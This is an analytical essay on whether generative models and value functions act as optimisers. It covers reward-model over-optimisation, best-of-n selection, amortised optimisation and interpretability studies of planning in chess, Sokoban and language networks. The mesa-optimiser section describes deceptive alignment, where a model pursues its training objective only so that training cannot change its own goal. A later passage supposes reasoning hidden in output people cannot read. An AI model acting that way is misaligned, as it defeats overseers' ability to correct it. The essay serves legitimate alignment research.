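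The conversion is always possible, but the result may be useless. One example is the toy value table that gives 1 to each face, 2 to one overrated non-face and 0 to the other 1,019 strings. Nearly all the probability goes to the many strings that score 0 when T is high, and to the overrated string when T is low. Even at the best temperature, about 0.29, a face comes up only 5.9% of the time. The leaky toy generator produces faces 99% of the time, and tilting it mildly by the same table raised that to 99.8%. The table can therefore improve a generator, even though it can't replace one. Cannell similarly argued that a model that has only learned to recognise good essays probably doesn't contain enough information to write them.

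Using a generator as a value function also loses something we might want. The original toy generator gives each face a log probability of −2 bits and everything else minus infinity. These scores separate faces from non-faces perfectly, but every face gets the same score, so they don't show which face anyone would prefer.

Preferences also don't determine a temperature. If we double every utility, a person's preferences stay the same, but the distribution proportional to exp(utility) becomes more concentrated. The same preferences therefore correspond to a family of distributions, from nearly uniform to nearly deterministic.

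### Language models as Q-functions

For language models, the conversion has a surprising consequence. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, treat the text so far as a state and the next token as an action. The network outputs a number called a logit for every possible token, and the usual formula turns logits into probabilities:

π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β), where V(s) = β log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/β)

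Here the logits correspond to Q, and β is the sampling temperature. In reinforcement learning, the same formula describes the best policy when a system gets extra reward for varying its choices. V is a "soft" maximum, closely related to the soft value function that guides diffusion samplers. Rafailov and colleagues prove a one-to-one correspondence between reward functions and optimal soft Q-functions in this setting, so every language model is optimal for some reward.

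Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, start from the rule that the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. They derive an exact translation between a model that scores whole texts and one that predicts the next token:

q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s followed by a)

Here r is the immediate score for adding token a, and V is the soft value of everything that could follow. When a ends the text, there is no V term.

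If every face in the toy generator has a total score of 0, every other string has minus infinity, and β = 1, then the soft value of an unfinished string is the logarithm of the number of faces that begin with it. It is log 4 after 0 and log 3 after 01, so the probability that 1 follows 0 is exp(log 3 − log 4), or 3/4, which is exactly how often the generator's pictures continue that way. An ordinary maximum would give 00 and 01 the same value, since both can lead to a face. The soft maximum also depends on how many faces each can lead to, which makes the result a sampler.

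Correct next-token probabilities depend on all the possible continuations, so these results undermine the argument that a model trained only to predict the next token cannot reflect what comes later. But they are weak evidence that a language model pursues a reward. The theorem applies equally to a model that produces random letters, and we find the reward by working backwards from whatever the model does. Hubinger and colleagues' recipe for giving a brick an objective works in much the same way. Rafailov and colleagues note that the resulting reward may not be well behaved.

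The exact translation also assumes functions that can take any values, like an enormous table. Converting a next-token model into a whole-text score takes little compute, but the reverse requires a sum over all continuations. With 50,000 tokens to choose from, there are about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens. A trained network has to approximate that sum from the preceding text alone. Blondel and colleagues prove that if no value of q is off by more than ε, the KL divergence between the two distributions is at most 2ε times the maximum length. For 1,000 tokens and an error of 0.01, this allows a divergence of 20 nats, which is too large for the bound to guarantee much. In their experiments with models small enough to calculate everything exactly, the two kinds of model reached the same minimum loss.

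The Q-function reading becomes more informative when developers have trained the model on preferences. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits a language model to people's choices without a separate reward model. The implied reward for a token is a constant, β, times the log of the ratio of the token's probability under the trained model to its probability under a reference model. Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and inserted a false salary and job level. The implied rewards changed mainly at the false words, even though the training data had compared only whole summaries.

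If a DPO model's log probabilities act as a learned score, searching for the most probable text should act like maximising that score. Rafailov and colleagues tested this with beam search on summaries of online posts, using GPT-4 as the judge. Keeping five partial texts instead of one raised the rate at which the model's summaries beat the reference summaries by 10–15%. With more than five, the summaries became extremely long and won less often. A generator's own probabilities can thus become a poor guide to quality when maximised, much as a reward model's scores can.

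Some researchers train language models as Q-functions. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) trains a model's logits to approximate Q-values in a path-finding task. *Q-SFT* explains that researchers more often add a newly initialised output layer, because learning values is very different from predicting the next token.

### Where each model is accurate

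Gao's distinction survives only as a difference in where a model needs to be accurate. If a generator wrongly gives a bad output a probability of one in a million, its users will see that output about once in a million samples. A program that maximises a score searches for the highest score wherever it is, so the low probability of a mistake no longer protects users.

Ordinary testing can miss this. The leaky toy generator produces the overrated string, whose score is too high by 2, once in 102,000 draws. If all the table's other scores are correct, its average squared error on the generator's output is about 0.00004. A developer who tested the table on a few thousand samples would probably find no errors, but a program that searches the whole table would still return the overrated string every time.

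*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three outputs. Two have a probability of 49% each and are 90% and 60% acceptable. The third has a probability of 2% and is 40% acceptable, but has a feature that the reward model wrongly rewards. The reward model looks useful in ordinary samples because it ranks the two common outputs correctly, but it gives its highest score to the third.

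Gao concluded that making a score reliable under strong optimisation is much harder than modelling typical examples. Cannell replied that more optimisation pressure gives better outputs according to the objective, and that it makes outcomes worse only in contrived scenarios. The toy table is contrived, so it can't settle the disagreement, which depends on what errors real scoring functions make.

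### The best of many noisy scores

The highest-scoring option tends to be overrated even when the scoring function's only flaw is random noise. Suppose 100 options are equally good, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The option with the highest score is overrated by about 2.5 on average, compared with 1.5 for ten options and 4.9 for a million. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives a general upper bound of √(2 log N) for N options, which is 3.03 for 100. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who has overestimated the item most.

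Overrating of this kind is disappointing but does not make selection harmful. Suppose the options also differ in true quality, with the same standard deviation as the errors. The best-scoring of 100 options will score about 3.5 above the average, and half of that lead, about 1.8, will be real. Perfect scores would give a gain of 2.5, so the noise reduces the gain by about 0.7, but choosing by the noisy scores is still far better than choosing at random. With errors like these, further selection keeps raising true quality. It can lower true quality only if the errors are worse among the highest scores.

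### DeepDream and adversarial images

Image classifiers provide clear examples of such errors. A classifier is a learned function that scores a picture for each category. In 2015 Alexander Mordvintsev, Christopher Olah and Mike Tyka, then at Google, published pictures made by a method that became known as DeepDream. Unlike ordinary training, the method keeps the network's weights fixed and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise a chosen score or the activity of a chosen layer.

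When the program started from a photograph of clouds, it filled the sky with animals and eyes. When it started from noise and maximised the score for a category, it also had to keep neighbouring pixels similar to produce a recognisable image. Even then, its dumbbells had parts of arms attached, presumably because the training photographs often showed someone lifting them. The network had learned a score that worked on photographs, and maximising that score produced pictures that exaggerated whatever raised it.

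An adversarial image is an ordinary photograph changed so slightly that people don't notice. In a well-known example from 2014, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy altered a photograph that a classifier had labelled "panda" with 58% confidence, and the classifier then labelled it "gibbon" with 99% confidence.

Such tiny changes work because they add up across the many numbers in a picture. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 150,000 pixel values, with weights of 1 or −1. Adding or subtracting 0.007 at random for each pixel typically changes the sum by about 2.7. Choosing each sign to match the pixel's weight raises the sum by 1,050. Random noise almost never matches the weights this closely, so a classifier can work well on noisy photographs and still misclassify photographs altered by a program that follows its gradient.

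Gao and Cannell agreed that DeepDream differs from ordinary generation by a diffusion model. Cannell used it as an example of what goes wrong when a program optimises only a classifier's score.

### Over-optimising a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), published in the same month as the exchange with Cannell. Measuring true quality would have required a huge number of human judgements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used these labels to train smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised responses for the proxy's score and checked the gold scores of those responses.

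They used both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. In each case the proxy score continued to rise, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score fitted these formulas:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. So if the gold score peaked at best-of-20, all the improvement would be gone by about best-of-10,000. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results of an experiment that went up to n = 60,000.

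Larger proxies and more data reduced the problem, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. In reinforcement learning, a penalty on divergence only had the effect of stopping earlier and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. Reinforcement learning also needed much more divergence than best-of-n to reach the same result, so KL divergence is not a fair way to compare how strongly different methods optimise.

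Gao and colleagues attribute part of the gap between proxy and gold scores to ordinary noise, and the eventual fall in the gold score to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better, which could be true of all its training examples but false of extremely long answers. Their set-up leaves out the error that arises because a real human rater's choices can differ from what the person actually wants.

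Later work found the same pattern elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted results from methods such as DPO that have no separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. This counts against Cannell's suggestion that the harmful cases are contrived, at least when a fixed reward model is strongly optimised against.

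Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models to find out how much additional data helps. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they tried best-of-n up to n = 8,192 and recorded the highest gold score at any n.

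That peak grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only about 40%. For the smallest proxy, a formula with log M fitted almost equally well, so the exact square-root form is less certain than the fact that growth is slow. Aouad and colleagues also proved, in a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, that no method of using the data can raise the average gain above a limit that grows with √(log M). They recommend letting the permitted divergence grow with log M, because allowing more risks over-optimisation.

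### When more selection does no harm

The rise and fall in true quality is common but not universal. Khalaf and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, true quality under best-of-n changes direction at most once as n grows. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The theorem therefore allows for steady improvement, although their paper calls over-optimisation inevitable.

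*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) shows which case to expect when every answer is either correct or incorrect. Best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring incorrect one. For small n, this depends mainly on which group has the higher average score, but for large n it depends on which group has more extreme scores.

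Suppose the scores in each group follow a bell curve. If correct answers have the higher average and their scores are at least as spread out, success approaches certainty as n grows. If the incorrect answers are more spread out, success eventually falls towards zero. The highest incorrect score catches up with the highest correct one at roughly

n = exp((difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²))

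If the averages differ by 1, this happens at around n = 3,000 when the standard deviations differ by 0.25, and at around n = 7 when they differ by 0.5. So a modest change in the spread of the scores can determine whether a developer ever notices a problem. Yano and colleagues found that scores from real reward models were consistent with this account.

More selection is also harmless when the score is never wrong. A program that checks mathematical proofs can reject every invalid one, so drawing more attempts can only help. If each attempt has a 1% chance of being correct, 500 attempts will include a correct one 99.3% of the time, and the checker will find it. With an imperfect score, success approaches certainty much more slowly, even in the favourable case.

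A reward model can have a small average error and still fall outside the favourable case. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites a proof that best-of-n over-optimises at large n when the reward model's error is fixed. The toy table is a simple example.

How well best-of-n appears to perform also depends on how success is measured. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) judges it by how often its output beats a competitor's, whereas earlier work that found it suboptimal used average reward. Suppose one output in a thousand is disastrous and loses 1,000 points. Avoiding these outputs would raise the average reward by one point but change the win rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, so a procedure can have a good win rate and still occasionally do great damage.

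Yano and colleagues propose a way to stop sampling before selection becomes harmful, without knowing which answers are correct. They fit two bell curves to the scores of the answers drawn so far, assume that the curve with the higher average belongs to the correct answers, and estimate the n at which the incorrect ones will catch up. If the reward model gives incorrect answers higher scores on average, that assumption is false and the estimate gives no protection.

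## Whether trained networks search for their answers

Reading a trained network's weights does not reveal whether the network compares possible answers or produces one directly, whereas reading a search program's code reveals the loop that compares candidates. A face generator or a Q-function could therefore still be an optimiser by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, if a search takes place within a single pass through the network.

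### Direct and amortised optimisation

Beren Millidge, writing for the AI safety company Conjecture, distinguishes two ways of producing a good answer. A direct optimiser searches when the problem arrives. For a problem x, it returns

y*(x) = the y that minimises L(y; x)

where L(y; x) measures how bad the answer y is. An amortised optimiser returns f(x; φ), the output of a function that has already learned from solved problems. Training chose its parameters:

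φ = the φ that minimises E[ℓ(y, f(x; φ))]

The average is over the solved examples (x, y), and ℓ measures how far the function's output is from the known solution. Millidge's original formulas are for a problem in Bayesian statistics, where the direct optimiser minimises KL[q(θ; x) ‖ p(x, θ)] over θ. The simpler versions here follow a commenter's suggestion.

The program that finds √2 by minimising (x² − 2)² is a direct optimiser. We could make an amortised optimiser by fitting a straight line to two solved examples, √1 = 1 and √4 = 2. The line gives (a + 2)/3 as the square root of a. For 2 it gives 1.333, fairly close to 1.414, without any search. For 100 it gives 34 instead of 10. The direct program can still find 10, although it needs smaller steps.

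Millidge argues that almost all of modern machine learning uses amortised optimisation, including generative models and model-free reinforcement learning, in which a network learns values or actions without a model of the world to plan with. Programs that plan by tree search use direct optimisation. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, an online summary of the essay, treats the two as ends of a spectrum.

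The term is older than the essay. It appears in *amortized optimization* (2017), a blog post whose writer believed they had coined it. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) precisely defines two types of amortised model. A fully amortised model maps a problem to an answer without access to the objective. A semi-amortised model can consult the objective as it works, usually several times. For example, a program could start from the straight line's guess of 1.333 for √2 and then use gradient descent on (x² − 2)². With the same learning rate as before, two steps take it to 1.410, which the original program reached in four steps from a guess of 1.

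Amos also shows that amortised training does not need solved examples, because developers can train the function to lower the objective directly, averaged over many problems. The trained function can be much faster than solving each problem from scratch. In one test on images of handwritten digits, a trained model handled 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds instead of 8 seconds. A shared function may fit each case less well than a separate search would, but Margossian and Blei (2023), in *Amortized Variational Inference*, study conditions under which it can do equally well.

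Whether something is amortised depends on which problem we have in mind. In Amos's example of robot control, the Q-function is the objective, and a policy network amortises the search for the action with the highest Q. But the Q-function also amortises a different problem, that of forecasting reward. We therefore cannot infer from a value function being amortised what happens when another program maximises it.

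### The limit of unlimited computing power

Millidge claims that direct and amortised optimisers would differ even with unlimited computing power. A direct optimiser would find the best answer according to its objective, while an amortised one would find the best posterior over answers, meaning the probabilities a perfect statistician would assign after seeing the training data. If 70% of the people in a dataset solve a certain problem correctly and 30% make the same mistake, a perfect amortised model gives the correct answer 70% of the time. A direct optimiser always gives the answer its objective ranks highest, which is the correct one unless the objective wrongly favours the mistake.

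Millidge applies this to the proposal to ask a language model for a textbook from the year 2100 that explains how to make AI safe. The training data contain no such textbook, only people's guesses about what one would contain, so a better model of the data would produce more convincing guesses. The same reasoning makes Millidge fairly optimistic about safety. If unsafe outputs are improbable given the data, then more computing power should make the model safer, and the main risk is that the model generalises badly, like the straight line at 100.

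This depends on the data staying fixed. One commenter pointed out that developers can use extra computing power to generate more data, and the network then also learns from any unwanted solutions in that data. AlphaGo Zero learned from its own searches in this way. Another commenter observed that best-of-n sampling runs a new search for every prompt, while reinforcement learning on the same reward model amortises that search. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that true quality eventually fell under both methods, so amortising a search does not remove the errors in its objective.

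A more basic objection is that anything can be described as modelling a distribution. A perfect chess player's moves have a distribution, and a network that models it exactly is as dangerous an opponent as the player. The same commenter said that shifting the problem to data quality does not help, because we could solve any problem with a dataset that contained the solution. Given this objection, Millidge's distinction can hold only as a claim about how trained networks generalise, and the mathematical form of the training objective cannot establish that claim.

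### Reward as a training signal

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, made a related argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). People often assume that a system trained by reinforcement learning wants reward. Turner replied that reward is a quantity in the training algorithm, and that its effect is to strengthen whatever computations came before it. In the simplest version of the algorithm, a network produces an output y, receives a reward r, and has its parameters changed by

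θ → θ + ε r ∂ log π(y)/∂θ

where π(y) is the probability that the network gave to y. A larger reward makes the same output more probable by a larger amount.

Suppose a network writes ten-bit strings and receives a reward of 1 for each face and 0 for anything else. After enough training, it writes only faces. If an engineer then rewards the string 1111111111 instead, without training the network further, it keeps writing faces, because nothing in it has to refer to the reward. A program that searches a table of rewards would switch to the new string at once. Turner also pointed out that training cannot reinforce a shortcut to high reward if the network never tries it.

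Millidge agrees with Turner that reward is not the target of amortised systems, which repeat and generalise behaviour that led to reward, but says that it is the target of a direct optimiser. Turner's argument shows that a trained policy need not pursue reward. Some policies may still learn to, for instance because they have learned how their developers score them and can use this when planning.

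### Mesa-optimisers

A network might also learn to search for something other than reward. Hubinger and colleagues call a trained model a mesa-optimiser if it contains its own search. The training algorithm is the base optimiser, and the developers choose its base objective. The mesa-optimiser searches by a mesa-objective, which nobody chose and which may differ from the base objective.

Suppose a network learns to search for symmetrical strings because every face in its training was symmetrical. As long as the alternatives are all asymmetrical, it picks a face every time and its developers notice nothing. If the alternatives include one of the 28 symmetrical strings that are not faces, it may pick that string instead. The better its search, the more reliably it will find such strings. Hubinger and colleagues also describe a worse case, deceptive alignment, in which a model pursues the base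 objective during training only to prevent training from changing its own objective.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" argues that training is likely to favour search where tasks vary a lot, because one search procedure can be simpler than a long list of rules. Limiting computing time makes search less likely. Millidge thinks powerful mesa-optimisers were hard to build with the networks of the time, because information passes through a fixed number of layers and search usually takes many repeated steps.

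Commenters objected that nobody has shown that direct optimisation needs loops. A small search doesn't need them. A network could score all 1,024 strings of the toy world in one layer, then find the best by comparing them in pairs, with each further layer keeping the better string from each pair. Ten rounds of comparison are enough, because each round halves the number of strings left and 1,024 is 2¹⁰. But the same design for strings of 100 bits would need about 10³⁰ units. A fixed-depth network can therefore check every option in a small set, but it needs good rules of thumb to narrow down a large one.

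### Chess without a search program

Chess is a good test because strong play seems to require looking ahead. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million online games and used Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that searches, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. They then trained a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, to predict the resulting 15.3 billion estimates. To play, a program runs the network on each legal move and picks the one with the highest prediction.

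The largest network, with 270 million parameters, solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles and reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against humans. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data, so it had not simply memorised the answers. In a tournament among programs, it was rated 2,299 and the version of Stockfish that supplied its training estimates was rated 2,711. That gap implies odds of about 11 to 1 in Stockfish's favour, so training gave the network much of the benefit of Stockfish's search, but not all of it.

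Ruoss and colleagues call this grandmaster-level play. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, think the label goes beyond the evidence, because online ratings run higher than ratings from face-to-face games and nobody has tested such networks at slow time controls.

These results show that a program can play very well without a tree search around the network. They don't show what happens inside the network, which might look ahead or might rely on a huge number of rules of thumb. The complete program still searches one move deep, like any program that picks the action with the highest Q.

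### Look-ahead inside a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a network with tree search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues removed the tree search and studied the network that proposes moves in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). The network has 15 layers and keeps a separate list of numbers for each square of the board. The researchers used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker network did not. Each solution has at least three moves, counting the opponent's reply as the second.

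The first experiment ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version of the same position, then copied the internal numbers for one square from the altered run into the original run. If this changes the answer, the network was using the information stored there. In the tenth layer, the square where the player's next move (the third move overall) would land had an unusually large effect. Replacing its numbers reduced the odds of the correct first move by the same factor as a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. On a logarithmic scale, the largest effect from any other square was less than a third as big, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands.

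They also found a component that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Setting one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, had a large effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles, at least equivalent to a fall from 50% to 18% in the probability given to the correct move. A simple classifier given only the network's internal numbers predicted the third move with 92% accuracy.

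Together these results are good evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. But it could do this by following one line of play without comparing several, and Jenner and colleagues chose positions where look-ahead was especially likely.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that a classifier could extract some information about the seventh move from the network's activations, though with low accuracy. In 609 puzzles with an alternative line of play, disrupting the activations for the squares of one line often made the network switch to the other, which suggests that it considers both. The importance of future squares varied greatly with the type of position, so there is no sign of a single search procedure that the network applies to all positions.

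The network can also look ahead successfully and then play a different move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, fed the numbers from each layer into the network's output stage to see which move it would have played if it had stopped there. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer gave the correct move but the final output did not. Jenner and colleagues' three tests still found look-ahead in these positions. In 87.3% of them, the correct move involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced it with a quieter move.

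Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers had learned a general preference for safe play. When they adjusted the internal numbers to counteract this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously missed. Leela also has a second output that estimates the chance of winning, and in 97% of these puzzles it rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the network's chosen move. The network is therefore not a clean example of a mesa-optimiser, since looking ahead is only one influence on its choice.

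Miłosz and colleagues trained a newer Leela network further on games against itself, with no tree search. After about 2,000 training steps, its accuracy on 100,000 puzzles had risen from 93.9% to 94.9%, while its playing strength stayed about the same or rose slightly. In the newly solved puzzles, the network had already ranked the correct move second or third. It solved none where it had previously given the correct move a probability below about 5%. In this case, training on game results mostly re-ranked moves the network already rated highly instead of finding new ones.

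A network trained on puzzles alone made the largest gains on tactical tests but lost about 260 rating points as a player. This affects how to interpret all the Leela experiments, because the way a network solves puzzles may not be the way it plays most of a game.

### Plans in Sokoban networks

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get a box stuck for good. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game from reward alone, with no built-in model of what its moves would do. The network was built to loop through its three layers three times before each move.

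Bush and colleagues first trained simple classifiers to predict, from the network's activations, the direction from which the player would next step onto each square and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. These routes seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes dropped an obvious route that turned out to be blocked.

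One experiment tested whether these plans affected behaviour, using levels with a short route and a long one. Changing the internal numbers in the network's last layer to favour the long route made the network send the player that way in 98.8% of cases and push a box that way in 80.6%. Changes of similar size in random directions succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases. In another experiment, the player was made to stand still for the first five steps of a level, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of calculation. The plans improved with each round, as would be expected if the network were searching iteratively.

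In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the mechanism in a Sokoban network. Particular groups of internal numbers store future moves, and learned weights extend the planned routes step by step from boxes and from goals. The network also has a form of backtracking, in which an obstacle produces negative values that spread back along the route and erase its last few steps, leaving room for an alternative.

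The Sokoban network studied by Bush and colleagues is the strongest evidence that amortised training can produce a direct optimiser. It learned by a model-free method, which Millidge counts as amortised, yet it forms, revises and acts on plans for levels it has never seen. They also report signs of planning in a Sokoban network without loops, which counts against the view that planning requires loops. However, their evidence that the first network evaluates its plans comes mainly from examples, and Sokoban suits this kind of network unusually well because each square of the board has its own place in the network's memory. They leave open whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in a general environment.

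### Gradient descent within a prompt

A language model can often pick up a rule from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. One explanation is that the network has learned to run a learning algorithm of its own.

Johannes von Oswald and colleagues made this precise in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023). Suppose the prompt contains pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) and asks for the y that goes with a new x. A simple approach is to assume y = wx, start with w = 0 and take one gradient step to reduce the squared error on the examples. With learning rate η, the prediction is

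η Σ yᵢ xᵢ x

For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a new x of 3 and η = 0.2, this gives 0.2 × (6 + 24) = 6, which fits the rule y = 2x. A simplified version of attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different positions, can compute exactly this sum by multiplying the new x by each earlier xᵢ and using the results to weight the yᵢ. Von Oswald and colleagues trained such attention layers on many regression problems and found that their predictions closely matched those of gradient descent. A network with several of these layers can carry out several steps of gradient descent.

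So a single pass can contain a learned optimisation algorithm, at least in a small network trained on problems designed for the purpose. Jenner and colleagues express the same reservation about earlier work of this kind. In 2023, Lingfeng Shen, Aayush Mishra and Daniel Khashabi compared in-context learning with gradient descent in an ordinary language model and found that the two responded differently to the order of the examples. One gradient step from zero is also just a weighted sum, so calling it a search adds little. *Iterative Amortized Inference* groups in-context learning and learned optimisers as amortised methods, which differ in whether they learn a starting point, an update rule or a direct mapping to predictions.

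Even where a network's computation exactly matches gradient descent, the objective is to fit the examples in the prompt. Doing this well makes the network better at predicting, which is different from having a goal in the world.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports evidence of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model. The researchers asked for a rhyming couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". They found internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the end of that line, before the model had written any of the second. This suggests that the model considered possible rhymes in advance, rather than looking for one only when it reached the end of the second line.

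When they then suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they also added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led sensibly to "green", even though this spoiled the rhyme. The planned word therefore influenced the words before it.

The study shows that at least two candidate endings were active at the same time, but it does not show that the model wrote out possible lines internally and scored them. Anthropic's researchers said their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the examples they published are not a random selection.

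### Planning in order to predict

Some alignment researchers think a network can plan ahead in this sense purely to make predictions. They call this mesa-induction, meaning that the network has learned to draw inferences, including about how a text will continue, without having any preference about how it continues.

Suppose half of the poets who write the line about grabbing a carrot are aiming for "rabbit" and half for "habit". Of those aiming for "rabbit", 80% begin the next line with "His", compared with 20% of those aiming for "habit". The correct probability for "His" is then 50%, and a network can calculate it only by taking the possible endings into account. If the next word is "His", the probability that the poet is aiming for "rabbit" rises to 80%. A perfect predictor would represent both endings and update their probabilities as the line went on, without aiming for either.

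The experiment with "green" fits this account too. A predictor that had become certain that the line would end in "green" would produce words that lead there. A model that gave up accuracy about the next word to make later words easier to predict would be better evidence of a goal. Ordinary training on text does not reward this, because the text is fixed and the loss at each word depends on the actual preceding words. However, Claude 3.5 Haiku had further training after this stage, so Anthropic's experiment does not show what a pure predictor would do.

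The same account covers Leela's network, which learned to predict the moves a tree search favoured. It fits the Sokoban network less well, since that network had no player to imitate and learned to plan because plans led to reward. Others reply that induction is itself a restricted kind of optimisation, since it looks for the hypotheses that best fit the data. That seems right, but searching for the best explanation of a text does not pose the threat that searching for the best way to control events might.

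### Training a network to imitate an optimiser

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) describe language models before reinforcement learning as dynamical systems but not optimisers. A dynamical system is anything whose present state determines how it moves to the next one, and a model that generates text is an example. They argue that a model becomes an optimiser only if developers train it to act as one.

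They tested how well this works by training small transformers to copy an optimiser's steps. The task was to find the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of four variables,

f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b)

where b is the lowest point and the matrix A makes the bowl much steeper in some directions than in others. An ordinary program walked downhill from 20,000 random starting points, taking 4,096 steps of fixed length each time. The networks, which had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, learned to predict each step from the current position, writing the numbers digit by digit as a language model writes text. In the test, each network started from 4,096 new points and followed its own predictions for 2,048 steps.

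Hägele and colleagues split the error in the final positions into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the average miss, and variance measures how much results scatter around their average. If an archer always hits a spot 3 cm to the left of the target, the squared error of 9 comes entirely from bias. If another archer hits 3 cm to the left half the time and 3 cm to the right the other half, the squared error is still 9, but it comes entirely from variance. Incoherence here means the share of error that comes from variance.

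Larger networks had lower bias and variance, but bias fell much faster, so a growing share of the remaining error was variance. Incoherence also increased during each run. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than that. The networks were never rewarded for reaching the lowest point and saw only correct steps in training, so they had little practice at recovering from their own mistakes. A network trained on its results might do better. The networks also always chose the most probable digit, so the variance comes from differences between starting points, not random sampling. Because incoherence is a share of the error, it can rise even while the network becomes a better optimiser in every respect.

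Hägele and colleagues also ran commercial and open models from 2025 on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually 30 or more times on each. The more reasoning or actions a task took, the larger the share of error that came from variance. Larger models were less incoherent on the easiest general-knowledge questions, but equally incoherent or slightly more so on the hardest. This is some evidence against the view that these models relentlessly pursue one wrong goal. But the tasks had well-specified targets, and Hägele and colleagues warn that bias could dominate where developers train a model on the wrong objective.

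Their theoretical argument is weaker. They say that dynamical systems which optimise a fixed loss have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems, so one picked at random would almost certainly not be an optimiser. But training does not pick at random. Developers routinely produce systems that play strong chess, although these are also a vanishingly small fraction of all possible systems. Describing a language model as a dynamical system also does not rule out that it optimises, because an optimising system in Flint's sense is a kind of dynamical system.

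### Reasoning over many passes

Millidge's point about fixed depth applies to a single pass through a network. When a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers, each pass can build on the results of earlier ones. A model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning can perform up to 100,000 layers of calculation in sequence. It can also write down an idea, find a fault in it and go back to an earlier step, as a tree search does.

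Millidge anticipated some of this in a 2022 essay, which describes step-by-step prompting as a very basic form of direct optimisation. The essay also raises the possibility of a mesa-optimiser that spans many forward passes and stores information in its own output, perhaps in a form people would not recognise. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length. Bush and colleagues compare the plan revisions in their Sokoban network with the self-correction of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained mainly in this way.

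Long reasoning may sometimes be aimless rather than a search for the answer. Hägele and colleagues found that a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy on difficult science questions and made most models slightly more coherent. But among attempts at the same question with the same budget, the longer ones were considerably more incoherent and differed little in accuracy.

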